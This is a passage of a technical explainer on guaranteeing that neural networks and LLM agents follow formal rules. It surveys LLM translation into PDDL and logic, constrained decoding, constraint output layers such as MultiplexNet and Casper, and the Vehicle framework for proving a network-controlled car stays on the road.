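Models have improved since then. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) compared four models under various prompts and agent designs, checking every action against hidden PDDL models. The best combination solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the plan in advance, but only 40% when it acted step by step, mostly without inspecting the state. Both rates are far better than the earlier 12%, but still too low to do without a validator. Repeated attempts can also be expensive.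 *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) paired OpenAI's o1 with external verifiers and stopped one trip-planning test early, after four rounds had cost $535.

A critic, like a planner, needs a model of the task. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest using language models to help write these task models too, with people checking the result. If the critic's version of *go* required a red light, it would approve the same one-step plan.

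Letting an agent decide when to call a planner or solver brings further risks. Kong and colleagues list three failures: the agent answers without calling the tool, states the problem wrongly, or ignores the tool's result. A small program that passes only validated plans to the car rules out the first and third failures, but not the second, because every decision must go through the validator, as it would through a concept bottleneck, but the problem may still be stated wrongly.

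### Masking tokens that would break the grammar

Engineers can at least make sure that a written problem is well formed by using constrained decoding. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible token a probability. In constrained decoding, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) explains, a parser reads the text so far and determines which tokens the grammar allows next. The system masks all other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero, then scales up the probabilities of the allowed tokens so that they sum to 1. If p(v) is the model's probability for token v and α is the total probability of the allowed tokens, each allowed token gets probability p(v)/α.

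Suppose the model is writing the initial state for the junction and has reached the colour of the light. The grammar allows only "red" or "green", but the light is amber. With probabilities invented for the example, one masking step looks like this:

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| amber | 0.50 | 0 |
| green | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| red | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| all others | 0.10 | 0 |

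Here α is 0.4, so the probability of "green" becomes 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The resulting file will parse but will be false whichever token the system picks. Masking guarantees only the form of the output, and here it removed the right answer, to which the model had given the highest probability. A grammar that included "amber" and "unknown" would have avoided the problem.

The guarantee also covers only finished output. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that models, especially small ones, can get stuck repeating something the grammar permits, such as blank space in a data file.

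Constraints can improve accuracy when they enforce more than punctuation. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) masks tokens that would break a programming language's type rules, for example by putting text where the program needs a number. This more than halved compilation errors in TypeScript across a range of models, and more of the programs worked as intended. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) proposes similar type constraints for PDDL. They could stop a model from naming a pedestrian where an action needs a traffic light, but they would not have caught the mistake at the junction, because "red" and "green" are both colours.

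Masking also changes how likely the model is to produce each valid output. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives a small example. A model writes three binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the rule is that exactly one digit must be 1. The valid outputs, 001, 010 and 100, are equally likely without the constraint, so each should have probability 1/3 with it. With masking, the first digit is still 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, because both can lead to a valid output. But a first digit of 1 can only lead to 100, so 100 gets probability 1/2, while 001 and 010 get 1/4 each.

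To keep the right proportions, the system would have to know how likely each prefix is to end in a valid output. If h is that probability, *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the correct probability for the next token v is

p(v) · h(prefix followed by v) / h(prefix)

In the example, h is 3/8 at the start and 1/4 after a first digit of 1, so the first digit should be 1 with probability (1/2)(1/4)/(3/8) = 1/3. Computing h exactly for a real language model is impractical because it requires summing over every possible continuation. Generating whole outputs until one is valid also gives the right proportions. This method takes 8/3 attempts on average here but could take very many under a strict grammar.

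The distortion can be much larger. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), masking raises the probability of one valid string from 1/17 to 1/2. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that the distortion builds up when the allowed tokens have low probability at many steps. When a model writes a planning file, masking can therefore steer it into a well-formed problem that it would rarely have written otherwise. The TypeScript programs still improved on balance, so the distortion does not always outweigh the benefit.

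### How often translations are wrong

Zuo and colleagues measured translation errors with a program that tests whether two PDDL problems are equivalent, even if they use different object names or leave obvious facts out of the goal. Their benchmark covers three simple domains, which involve stacking blocks, moving balls and painting floor tiles. In 2024, a planner could solve 94.4% of the problems that GPT-4o wrote, but only 24.8% were correct.

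That figure is out of date, though it is still cited, for example in the August 2026 survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested newer models on samples of about 60 problems, allowing up to two repairs. They accepted a problem if it parsed, fitted the domain file, led to a valid plan and satisfied a language model acting as a critic. They then compared it with a reference version. The table gives results for prompts without a worked example.

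| Model | Problems | Accepted | Matched the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Zuo and colleagues' benchmark | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Zuo and colleagues' benchmark | 100% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Zuo and colleagues' benchmark | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | with durations or quantities | 98.3% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | with durations or quantities | 93.3% | 25.0% |

Errors have nearly disappeared on the simple domains, though a perfect score on 60 problems is compatible with a true error rate of almost 5%. The descriptions were also fairly close in structure to the PDDL, which makes them easier to translate than a passenger's or a manager's instructions would be.

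The last two rows cover problems with durations or quantities. Rosa and colleagues had no equivalence test for these, so they required an exact match apart from object names. A translation can fail this and still be a reasonable reading of the task. The true error rate is probably well below 75–93%, but their results don't show how far below.

Other work on problems with durations suggests that serious errors do occur there. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026), models writing PDDL directly got 99% of the actions right but only 10% of the dependencies between them and 1% of the goals. The planner could often solve the resulting files, but its plans could skip required actions, and only 0.1% of the plans were correct. Having the model write a simpler intermediate description first raised this to 79.3%. Translating a perfect intermediate description into PDDL still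 gave only 83.9%, while translating the same description for a constraint solver gave 100%. The choice of formal language can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

Results on more natural requests are good but not perfect. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and the best reached 96%, though they had to write only the goal. The researchers work for a company, Filuta AI.

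*NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates requirements into temporal logic, which can express rules about order and time such as "never set off before the light is green". It scores 96.4% and 100% on two strict test sets, but only after its developers found ambiguities and inconsistencies in the benchmarks and removed 48.43% of the data. Removing ambiguous sentences is a sensible way to measure translation, since they have no single right answer. But people often write ambiguous requirements, and engineers in practice still have to deal with them.

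### Detecting a wrong translation

A solver's verdict can't reveal every mistake. Suppose the correct constraint is "speed is greater than 30" and the model writes "speed is less than 30". Each constraint has a solution, so the solver reports "satisfiable" for both. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) counts a translation as wrong in this way if it gets the same verdict as a reference version but isn't logically equivalent to it. The paper tests equivalence by using a solver to check whether either version can be true while the other is false. Of 950 translations that language models produced, 260 were wrong in this way.

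They also trained a language model to spot such errors from the original text and the translation, without seeing the reference. Given one correct and one wrong translation at random, it scored the correct one higher 96.1% of the time. Checking whether several attempts agreed reached 86.3%, and the solver's verdict alone 50%, the same as guessing. About a third of the test cases used problem statements that had also appeared in training, but leaving these out lowered the model's result only to 95.5%. A detector this good could help decide which translations a person should review, but it is still a neural network that makes errors, so a result that relies on it is no longer a proof.

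An ordinary language model may do much worse as a critic. Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 outputs by hand and found that their critic, GPT-4.1 mini, had judged only 13 correctly. It accepted three translations that misrepresented the task and rejected eight that were faithful. Stronger models would probably do better, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out a circularity in any automatic check of meaning, since formally verifying a translation requires a formal model of the task that is already correct.

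Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a product called Automated Reasoning checks, which relies on this kind of translation to test a chatbot's answers against a company's written policies. *VERAFI* (2025) describes the underlying method, in which a language model turns documents into logical rules that a solver can use. Customers can then test the rules with sample questions and answers, as AWS explains in *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). The chatbot's answer also has to become a logical statement before a solver can check it, so two translations can go wrong.

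In its December 2024 preview announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), AWS promised "a verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. It claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" when it announced the general release in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and repeated the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). There seems to be no published independent test of that figure. It also doesn't show how often the product approves an incorrect response, which matters more to a company relying on it.

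The conclusion of a valid proof always follows from its premises, so the missing 1% of accuracy presumably comes from the translations. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, list deployed policy checks among the systems that combine a language model with a solver, and they describe the guarantee these systems give as conditional. The solver proves what follows from the rules it receives, but those rules may misstate the policy.

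## The case for building the rules into the output layer

A constraint layer turns whatever scores a network computes into an output that obeys the rule, whereas a symbolic checker can reject an answer but needs another program to supply a better one. Advocates of constraint layers consider this the surest guarantee available. The guarantee doesn't depend on the network's weights, so engineers can retrain the network without redoing the proof. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, present such layers as an alternative to certifying a network after training. They argue that verification tools struggle with large networks and that testing can't show that a network always obeys a rule.

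### Why a penalty in training is not enough

Many researchers instead teach a network a rule by adding a penalty to its training loss. For the rule "a red light implies braking", training could minimise

L_Y + λ · max(0, *red* − *brake*)

Here L_Y is the ordinary error in the answers and λ sets how much violations count. If the network outputs 0.9 for *red* and 0.4 for *brake*, the penalty is 0.5λ, so training favours weights that break the rule less. But training also favours weights that fit the data, and the compromise may still break the rule on some images. The penalty is not applied after training, so nothing corrects the outputs if a new image produces 0.9 and 0.4 again.

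*MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021) compared penalizing rule violations with building the rule into the network, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The classes fall into 20 groups. Maples and oaks, for example, are both in the tree group. The rule required the network to give one group at least a set probability, such as 95%. The penalty came from DL2, a framework that measures how far an output is from satisfying a rule. Two networks obeyed the rule by construction. One was a hierarchy designed by hand for this task, which predicts the group first and then the class, and the other was MultiplexNet, the paper's own method.

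| Network | Class accuracy | Group accuracy | Rule satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 75.0% | 84.0% | 83.8% |
| Penalty (DL2) | 75.3% | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| Hand-designed hierarchy | 71.2% | 84.7% | 100% |
| MultiplexNet | 74.4% | 85.4% | 100% |

The penalty raised the share of outputs that satisfied the rule by only two percentage points. A larger λ might have raised it further, but it still would not have guaranteed that every output satisfied the rule. MultiplexNet provided that guarantee on this dataset with only a small loss of class accuracy, 0.6 points compared with the unconstrained network, and it gained 1.4 points of group accuracy.

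However, the rule is a weak constraint. MultiplexNet chose the wrong group for 14.6% of the images and still satisfied the rule on them, by giving a wrong group the required probability.

### Raising the braking score

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's constraint module is a final layer with no weights of its own. It takes a score between 0 and 1 for each label. For the braking rule, it leaves *red* unchanged and computes

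*brake* = max(the network's score for *brake*, *red*)

If the network's scores are 0.9 for *red* and 0.4 for *brake*, the module raises *brake* to 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the system then reports a red light and brakes. Because *brake* can never be lower than *red*, the system brakes whenever it reports a red light, whatever the threshold.

Suppose there is a red light, but the network gives *red* a score of only 0.2. The larger of 0.4 and 0.2 is 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the car doesn't brake. The rule still holds because the system hasn't reported a red light. The layer guarantees that the system brakes whenever it reports a red light, but it doesn't check whether the system's reports are correct.

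The module also handles rules with several conditions, including conditions that require something to be absent. It scores "not A" as 1 minus the score of A, and gives a list of conditions the lowest of their scores. For the rule "if there is a car in front and it is not pulling away, brake", a *car* score of 0.8 and a *leaving* score of 0.3 give min(0.8, 1 - 0.3) = 0.7, so the module raises *brake* to at least 0.7. When several rules lead to the same label, the module uses the highest score.

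There is one restriction on how rules may depend on each other. If a rule uses the absence of one label to infer a second, no chain of rules may lead from the second label back to the first. The following pair breaks this restriction:

- If the light is not red, it is green.
- If the light is not green, it is red.

If the network gives both colours a score of 0, the module could satisfy both rules by setting either *red* or *green* to 1, and the rules don't determine which. Applying both rules to the original scores would set both colours to 1, so the system would report that the light is red and green at once.

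When the restriction holds, the module can compute labels in stages, using a label's absence only after that label's final score is known. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz prove that the result is the unique smallest set of labels that includes every label the network predicted and satisfies all the rules. Finding it takes time proportional to the number of rules. Without the restriction, there may be several smallest sets or none, and the search can take exponential time.

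Their version for graphics processors runs faster but can be much larger, because it first combines chains of rules into single rules. Suppose a label requires ten conditions, and each condition can be inferred from either of two others. These 21 rules expand into 59,069.

A more serious limitation is that the rules can only add labels. They can't forbid two labels from occurring together, so predicting every label would satisfy every rule. Driving needs such prohibitions. ROAD-R, a dataset that Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues published in 2022, attaches 243 logical requirements to driving videos labelled with road users, their actions and their locations. One requirement is that a traffic light cannot be both red and green. The researchers found that leading networks of the time often violated the requirements, so learning from the videos alone was not enough to satisfy them.

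### Training with the layer in place

Adding the module can teach the network the wrong thing. Suppose an image shows a car in front and no red light, and the network gives *red* 0.3 and *brake* 0.1. The module raises *brake* to 0.3 to match *red*. The correct answer is to brake, so ordinary training tries to raise that output further. It can only do so by raising *red*, which reduces the total training loss even though *red* should be 0. The network therefore learns to report a red light that isn't there.

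Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz fix this with a different loss, which lets *red* count towards *brake* only when the image really contains a red light. In the example, training then lowers *red* and raises *brake*. They prove that this loss never pushes the network's score for any label in the wrong direction.

They predicted gene functions on eight datasets and scored each model by the area under its precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.264 with the module and the special loss, 0.242 with the module and the ordinary loss, and 0.244 when they trained the network without the module and added it afterwards. The gain over adding the module afterwards therefore came entirely from the special loss.

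The full system also did best on 17 of 20 datasets with hierarchical labels, where every member of a subclass must also belong to the larger class. These datasets covered genes, medical images, microalgae and emails, with up to 4,166 labels. On another 16 datasets with more general rules, the system had the best average rank on all six accuracy measures. But an algorithm had extracted those rules from the data, so they probably fit the labels better than an engineer's rules would. The advantage over adding the module afterwards was also smaller on these datasets, and on one measure it was not statistically significant.

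Every version of the network in these comparisons satisfies the rules. The comparisons show that taking the rules into account during training helps, but they don't show how much the rules raise or lower accuracy compared with leaving them out.

### One transformation for each case

MultiplexNet can express rules about quantities, such as "the light is not red, or the car slows by at least 3 metres per second every second". It accepts any linear inequalities combined with "and", "or" and "not". A solver first rewrites the rule as a list of alternative cases, and the output layer has a separate transformation for each.

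In this example, the first transformation sets *red* to 0 and leaves the deceleration free. The second sets *red* to 1 and computes the deceleration as

3 + ln(1 + eᶻ)

where z is any number from the network. The logarithm is always positive, so the result is always above 3. For z = −1 it is about 3.31. The network also learns which case to choose, and the rule holds whichever it picks. If it picks the first case when the light is red, the car may drive on.

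The computation required depends on the number of cases, which can grow exponentially with the number of rules. Twenty independent rules with two cases each can produce 2²⁰ combined cases, or more than a million. Hoernle and colleagues computed the training loss for every case in their experiments, which would be infeasible with a million cases.

The rules sometimes make up for missing labels. In one experiment, each example consisted of four images of handwritten digits, and the digits in the first two always added up to the two-digit number formed by the other two. The network learned to name digits with 97.5% accuracy without seeing any labels. However, the results depended heavily on its random starting weights, and this figure covers only the five best runs, which the researchers chose without using the labels.

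Hoernle and colleagues acknowledge that experts can't always state a rule that holds for every image. For example, "dogs have four legs" fails for photographs that don't show all the legs.

### Staying inside a convex region

Some outputs are quantities that must stay within a fixed region. If the region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, a simple geometric construction is enough. Konstantinov and Utkin (2023), in *A New Computationally Simple Approach for Implementing Neural Networks*, start from a point p inside the region. The network outputs a direction r and a number s, and the layer computes

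x = p + σ(s) · α · r

Here α is the distance to the nearest boundary in that direction, measured in multiples of r, and σ squeezes s into the range from 0 to 1. The output always lies on the line from p to the boundary, so it can't leave the region. The layer can also reach, or come as close as needed to, every point in the region, so it doesn't rule out any permitted answer.

For example, suppose a network sets a car's throttle and brake. Neither can be negative, and their sum can be at most 1. Let p be (0.2, 0.2) and r be (0.3, −0.1). Starting from p, the brake reaches 0 after two steps along r and the sum reaches 1 after three, so α = 2. If σ(s) = 0.5, the layer moves one step and outputs a throttle of 0.5 and a brake of 0.1.

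With n outputs and m linear constraints, the layer takes on the order of nm operations. It also handles equations and convex quadratic constraints, though the quadratic ones take about n²m operations. The constraints can depend on the input, as long as the system can find an interior point each time.

"*Brake* is at least *red*" is a linear constraint, so this layer can enforce it. "Either *red* is at most 0.5 or *brake* is at least 0.5" describes an L-shaped region, which is not convex, so the method doesn't apply. Rules with "or" often have this problem.

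Konstantinov and Utkin tested the layer mostly on optimisation problems with up to ten variables and 200 constraints, where its median error relative to a conventional solver was at most 1.4%. They also replaced the standard final layer of a face-recognition network with it, using constraints that only require the outputs to form a probability distribution. The network still learned the task, but more slowly when trained with the usual loss. They reported training and test loss rather than accuracy and did not compare the layer with a penalty, so their results provide little evidence of how much the guarantee reduces accuracy.

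### Giving forbidden outputs zero probability

Semantic probabilistic layers assign a probability to each complete combination of outputs. They set the probability of every forbidden combination to zero and scale up the rest to sum to 1. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.4 to braking, and treats the two as independent.

| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
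| Red light, brake | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Red light, no braking | 0.54 | 0 |
| No red light, brake | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| No red light, no braking | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The most likely combination is now a red light with braking. The probability of braking has risen from 0.4 to 0.87, but the probability of a red light has fallen from 0.9 to 0.78 because, under the rule, a low score for braking is evidence against a red light. If the network assigns a real red light a probability of only 0.2, the most likely combination is no red light and no braking, and the rule lowers the probability of a red light to 0.09.

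Unlike masking tokens one at a time in constrained decoding, this method preserves the relative probabilities of permitted outputs. It requires adding up the probabilities of all permitted combinations, which is difficult because n yes-or-no outputs have 2ⁿ possible combinations. For some rules, probabilistic circuits make this practical by arranging the calculation as a network of sums and products that gives the exact total in a single pass.

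The circuit can still be too large or too slow. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) reports that a semantic probabilistic layer took 4.1 seconds per pass through the training data on a task with two handwritten digits. With 16 digits, it exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example. It also timed out on both route-finding tasks, so the paper gives no accuracy figure for it on those tasks.

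### Moving to the nearest permitted output

Projection replaces a forbidden output with the nearest permitted one. Exact projection usually requires solving an optimisation problem for every input. Casper, the layer that Konathala and colleagues built, uses a shortcut for outputs that each take a value from a fixed list. It can enforce any rule of propositional logic over such outputs, including the prohibitions that the min-max module can't express.

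The layer processes the outputs one at a time, in an order the engineer chooses. Suppose it processes the colour of the light first and then the action. The network gives red a score of 0.9, so Casper leaves the colour unchanged. The rule now permits only braking, but the network gives braking 0.4 and driving on 0.6. Casper averages the two scores and adds a small margin to put braking ahead, for example 0.505 against 0.495. When the rules permit more than one value, Casper picks the one the network scored highest.

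The order in which the outputs are settled can determine what the car does. If Casper settles the action first, it keeps "drive on", since nothing has yet ruled it out. The rule then forbids red, so the layer changes the reported colour to amber or green and the car drives on. The guarantee holds in either order, so an engineer has to put the outputs that describe the road before the outputs that act on the description.

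Before the system runs, Casper compiles the rules to make sure that early choices never leave a later output without a permitted value. If there are r rules and n outputs, each with at most k values, the work is bounded by a multiple of

(r + n) · kʷ⁺¹

where w is the largest number of earlier outputs that the rules tie to any one output. With ten values, raising w from 3 to 10 multiplies this bound by ten million. The order of the outputs affects w as well, so the cheapest order to compile may not be the safest one.

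Konathala and colleagues tested Casper on maps from the computer game Warcraft II. The network takes a map as input and must output the minimum-weight path from one corner to the opposite one. A path is valid if it is connected, stays on the grid and reaches the goal. CCN+ is a later method related to the min-max module, and CTSketch is a faster method that only approximates the rules.

| Method | Valid, 12×12 | Cheapest, 12×12 | Valid, 30×30 | Cheapest, 30×30 |
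|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| CTSketch | 62.8% | 60.4% | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| CCN+ | 100% | 74.2% | timed out | timed out |
| Casper | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |
| Casper added after training | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| Casper removed after training | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |

Casper improved both accuracy and validity on both sizes of map. Most of the benefit came from having the layer present when the network runs. Adding it to an existing network gave nearly the same result. In these tests, a network trained with Casper but run without it was hardly better than an unconstrained one, so training with the layer did not teach the network to follow the rule by itself.

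On the larger maps, every path was valid, but about 88% were not the lowest-cost path. A conventional shortest-path program would always find the lowest-cost path if it had the right cost for each square. Konathala and colleagues left out methods that predict the costs and pass them to such a program, because those methods solve a different version of the task. This is fair for comparing layers, but an engineer who needed a route would want to know how much better those methods did.

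The rule as written also permits paths that return to the same square, so the researchers removed loops from every method's paths before scoring them. Encoding their exact definition of a path would have been harder.

Casper's speed is clearest in a task that adds up as many as 1,024 handwritten digits. With 1,024 digits, Casper took about 240 seconds per pass through the training data, the same as CTSketch, while the other exact methods had timed out at 16 digits. From 16 digits upwards, it was also more accurate than the approximate methods CTSketch and A-NeSI. But Casper guarantees only that the total matches the digits the network predicts, and those predictions may be wrong. A network that classifies each digit correctly 99.5% of the time would get all 1,024 right only about 0.6% of the time.

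Results on other tasks were mixed. Casper added two 100-digit numbers correctly 13.8% of the time, against 28.0% for DeepSoftLog, an approximate method that uses carrying from one digit to the next. Casper completed 66.0% of Sudoku boards correctly, compared with 25.2% for CTSketch. Passing Casper's boards to a program that blanked out doubtful cells and then to a logic solver raised the result to 84.7%. None of these tests included a network trained with a penalty, so Hoernle and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 remain the most direct comparison.

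### Rules that exclude real situations

A hard rule can also make a system's outputs false. Suppose an engineer adds a second rule to the dashcam system, "if a lorry is close behind, don't brake". If there is a red light ahead and a lorry close behind, no action satisfies both rules. Casper's compilation step would detect this conflict and derive a new rule, that a red light and a close lorry never occur together. When both are present, the layer would have to report that one of them isn't there.

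This is a mistake in the rules, and compilation at least exposes it, because an engineer can read the derived rule before anyone drives the car. The min-max module could not express the second rule, because that rule concludes that something is absent. An engineer could define a separate label for "don't brake", but the module would then raise the scores of both *brake* and "don't brake", and nothing would flag the contradiction.

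Some exceptions to a rule can't be foreseen. Hoernle and colleagues accept that a system with fixed limits may be unable to do something undesirable to avoid something worse. They argue that experts should define the limits anyway, so they can design and test for known worst cases. A penalty leaves more room for exceptions, but it gives no control over which rules the network will break or when.

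## The case for proving the whole program around the network

A constraint layer makes each output obey a rule, but safety often depends on what happens over thousands of outputs, as ordinary code acts on them and the world changes in response. A car can drift off the road even if every steering command obeys the rule. Some researchers in program verification therefore treat the network as a subroutine. They try to prove a theorem about the program that calls it, and require the network to have only the properties the proof needs.

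Proving the whole program can make the network much easier to specify. For example, we can prove that a car stays on the road without defining good steering, by finding a range of commands that keeps the car on the road and proving that the network's commands always fall within it.

### Three lemmas

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) divides such a proof into three lemmas. Let s be the ordinary program, which calls a function that takes and returns quantities people understand, such as a position in metres and a change of speed. Networks work best on scaled numbers without units, so the program first converts the inputs with an embedding function e, then runs the network f, and finally converts the result back with another function u. The function that s calls is therefore u ∘ f ∘ e.

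The proof needs one property for the whole program (Ψ), one for the function it calls (Φ) and one for the network alone (Ξ).

1. Program: for every function h, if Φ(h) is true, then Ψ(s(h)) is true.
2. Link: for every network g, if Ξ(g) is true, then Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e) is true.
3. Network: Ξ(f) is true.

Together, the lemmas imply that the program satisfies Ψ when it uses the trained network. This is assume-guarantee reasoning with an extra step for the change of units, so engineers who retrain the network only have to redo the third proof.

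Different tools suit the first and third lemmas. In an interactive theorem prover, a person writes a proof and the computer checks every step. These provers can handle loops, physics and induction, so they suit the program lemma. Automatic network verifiers, which use solvers and bound propagation, suit the network lemma.

Neither kind of tool suits the link. Network verifiers can't reason about arbitrary conversion code, or about values that aren't continuous numbers. An interactive prover could reason about the code, but its user would first have to write Ξ by hand, as a condition on unitless numbers, and that condition might involve tens of thousands of inputs. This problem is called the embedding gap. Daggitt and colleagues say that in practice engineers write the specification three times, for the training software, the network verifier and the interactive prover. They then have to judge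 informally whether the versions agree.

### A car in a crosswind

The main example in Daggitt and colleagues' paper adapts a problem that Boyer, Green and Moore published in 1990, in which the controller was ordinary code. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while a crosswind pushes it sideways. At each time step the wind speed changes by at most 1, and a sensor reports the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. A small neural network takes the current and previous readings and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road, however long it drives.

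Let p be the car's position, v its sideways velocity, w the wind speed, r the sensor reading and c the network's output. If δ is the change in the wind and ε is the sensor error, each step works as follows:

- The wind changes: wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + δₜ₊₁.
- The car moves: pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + vₜ + wₜ₊₁.
- The sensor takes a reading: rₜ₊₁ = pₜ₊₁ + εₜ₊₁.
- The network corrects the velocity: vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + cₜ₊₁, where cₜ₊₁ depends on rₜ₊₁ and rₜ.

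The condition on the controller, Φ, is that whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre line,

|cₜ + 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁| < 1.25

If a car has just moved from pₜ₋₁ to pₜ and nothing changes, it will move the same distance again and reach 2pₜ − pₜ₋₁. The readings give an estimate of that position, 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁, and adding the network's correction must bring this estimate to within 1.25 metres of zero. For example, if the last two readings are 0.5 and 1, the estimate is 1.5, so the correction must lie between −2.75 and −0.25.

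The state equations show why this is enough. The last move was pₜ − pₜ₋₁ = vₜ₋₁ + wₜ. The next position is

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + (vₜ₋₁ + cₜ) + (wₜ + δₜ₊₁) = 2pₜ − pₜ₋₁ + cₜ + δₜ₊₁

Each position is the reading minus the sensor error, so this equals

pₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁) − 2εₜ + εₜ₋₁ + δₜ₊₁

The network's condition keeps the bracket below 1.25 in size. The three sensor errors add at most 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and the wind adds at most 1. The car is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre line, which is half the width of the road.

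The rest of the proof is by induction. If the last two positions were within 3 metres of the centre, the readings were within 3.25 metres, so the condition applies and the next position is also within 3 metres. A car that starts at rest on the centre line with no wind is at most 1 metre away after the first step, so it stays on the road at every later step. The only proven fact about the network that this argument uses is the bound of 1.25 on the bracket.

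The theorem is still about a very simple model. The wind speed can rise by 1 at every step without limit, so after 100 steps it could be 100, and the car would need a sideways velocity of about −100 to stay in place. The model allows that velocity, but no real car could reach it. The task doesn't need a network either, because the formula cₜ = rₜ₋₁ − 2rₜ makes the bracket exactly zero. Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy, but it shows how a program theorem can leave a network some freedom. The network's output may differ from that formula by up to 1.25 metres, so it can also serve other goals, such as a smoother ride.

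### One specification, three translations

Vehicle is a language and compiler. An engineer writes the controller's condition once, in metres, along with the conversion that the program applies to the readings. Here the conversion is (x + 4)/8, which maps −4 to 4 metres onto 0 to 1. The compiler then translates the specification for each of the three tools.

For the network verifier, Marabou, the range from −3.25 to 3.25 metres becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625. Marabou searches for counterexamples, so Vehicle gives it the negation of the condition as two queries. If x₀ and x₁ are the scaled current and previous readings and y is the network's output, the queries ask whether any inputs in that range give

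y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25  or  y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75

If Marabou shows that neither is possible, the controller satisfies its condition. If it finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres.

Someone who did this translation by hand might round the range to 0.1–0.9. Marabou's proof would still succeed, but it would cover readings only up to 3.2 metres from the centre, while the program proof needs 3.25. The embedding gap makes this kind of mistake easy to miss, because 0.9 has no obvious meaning to someone checking the car's specification.

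For training, Vehicle uses DL2 or a similar method to turn the condition into a penalty. The penalty can't guarantee that the trained network obeys the condition, but it makes training more likely to produce a network that Marabou can prove safe.

Vehicle exports the condition to Agda, an interactive prover, as a fact about an unspecified function and leaves out the network. When Agda checks the proof, it calls Vehicle, which looks up Marabou's stored result and compares a digital fingerprint of the current network file with that of the file Marabou verified. If someone has retrained the network since then, the proof fails. Vehicle uses a stored result because people may ask Agda to check a proof several times a minute, and running Marabou each time would be too slow.

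Vehicle can now export to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra as well as Agda. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* reports a safety proof for the car in all four provers. The paper contrasts this with earlier work by Teuber and colleagues, who proved the program and network parts in separate tools and combined the proofs on paper. The choice of prover can limit what the theorem covers. Agda's standard library has no real numbers, so Vehicle uses fractions there, which rules out networks with functions such as tanh.

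Vehicle can use Marabou to prove only properties that Marabou supports. The condition has to be linear, and it can't mix "for every" with "there exists". If a specification breaks either restriction, the compiler reports where the problem arose, which helps because some specifications run to more than 300 lines. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes CAISAR, a similar language that works with many more network verifiers but doesn't connect their results to an interactive prover.

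### How large a network each kind of prover can handle

According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network verified entirely inside an interactive prover by 2025 had a few hundred neurons, or a few thousand weights. They put the limit for specialised network verifiers at millions of neurons. Both figures are records, and a verifier that proves one property of a large network may fail to prove another property of a much smaller one.

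General-purpose automatic solvers, which can reason about a network and its surroundings together, also run out of capacity quickly. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Zhou and Tripakis (2023) tested one such solver, Z3, on a small navigation task. A network takes an object's two coordinates and outputs its movement in each direction. At every step, the object moves by a tenth of the output and must stay inside a rectangle.

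The proof uses an inductive invariant, which is a set of safe states that includes every starting state and that the system can't leave in a single step. If such a set exists, the system is safe forever. The hard part is to prove that no step leaves the set. Write I for "the current state is in the set", I′ for "the next state is in the set", N for the network's behaviour and E for the environment's. Z3 then has to prove

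(I and N and E) ⇒ I′

Z3 struggles with N when the network is large, and network verifiers can't handle this E. Zhou and Tripakis therefore look for a statement B, called a bridge, that splits the problem in two:

(I and N) ⇒ B  and  (B and E) ⇒ I′

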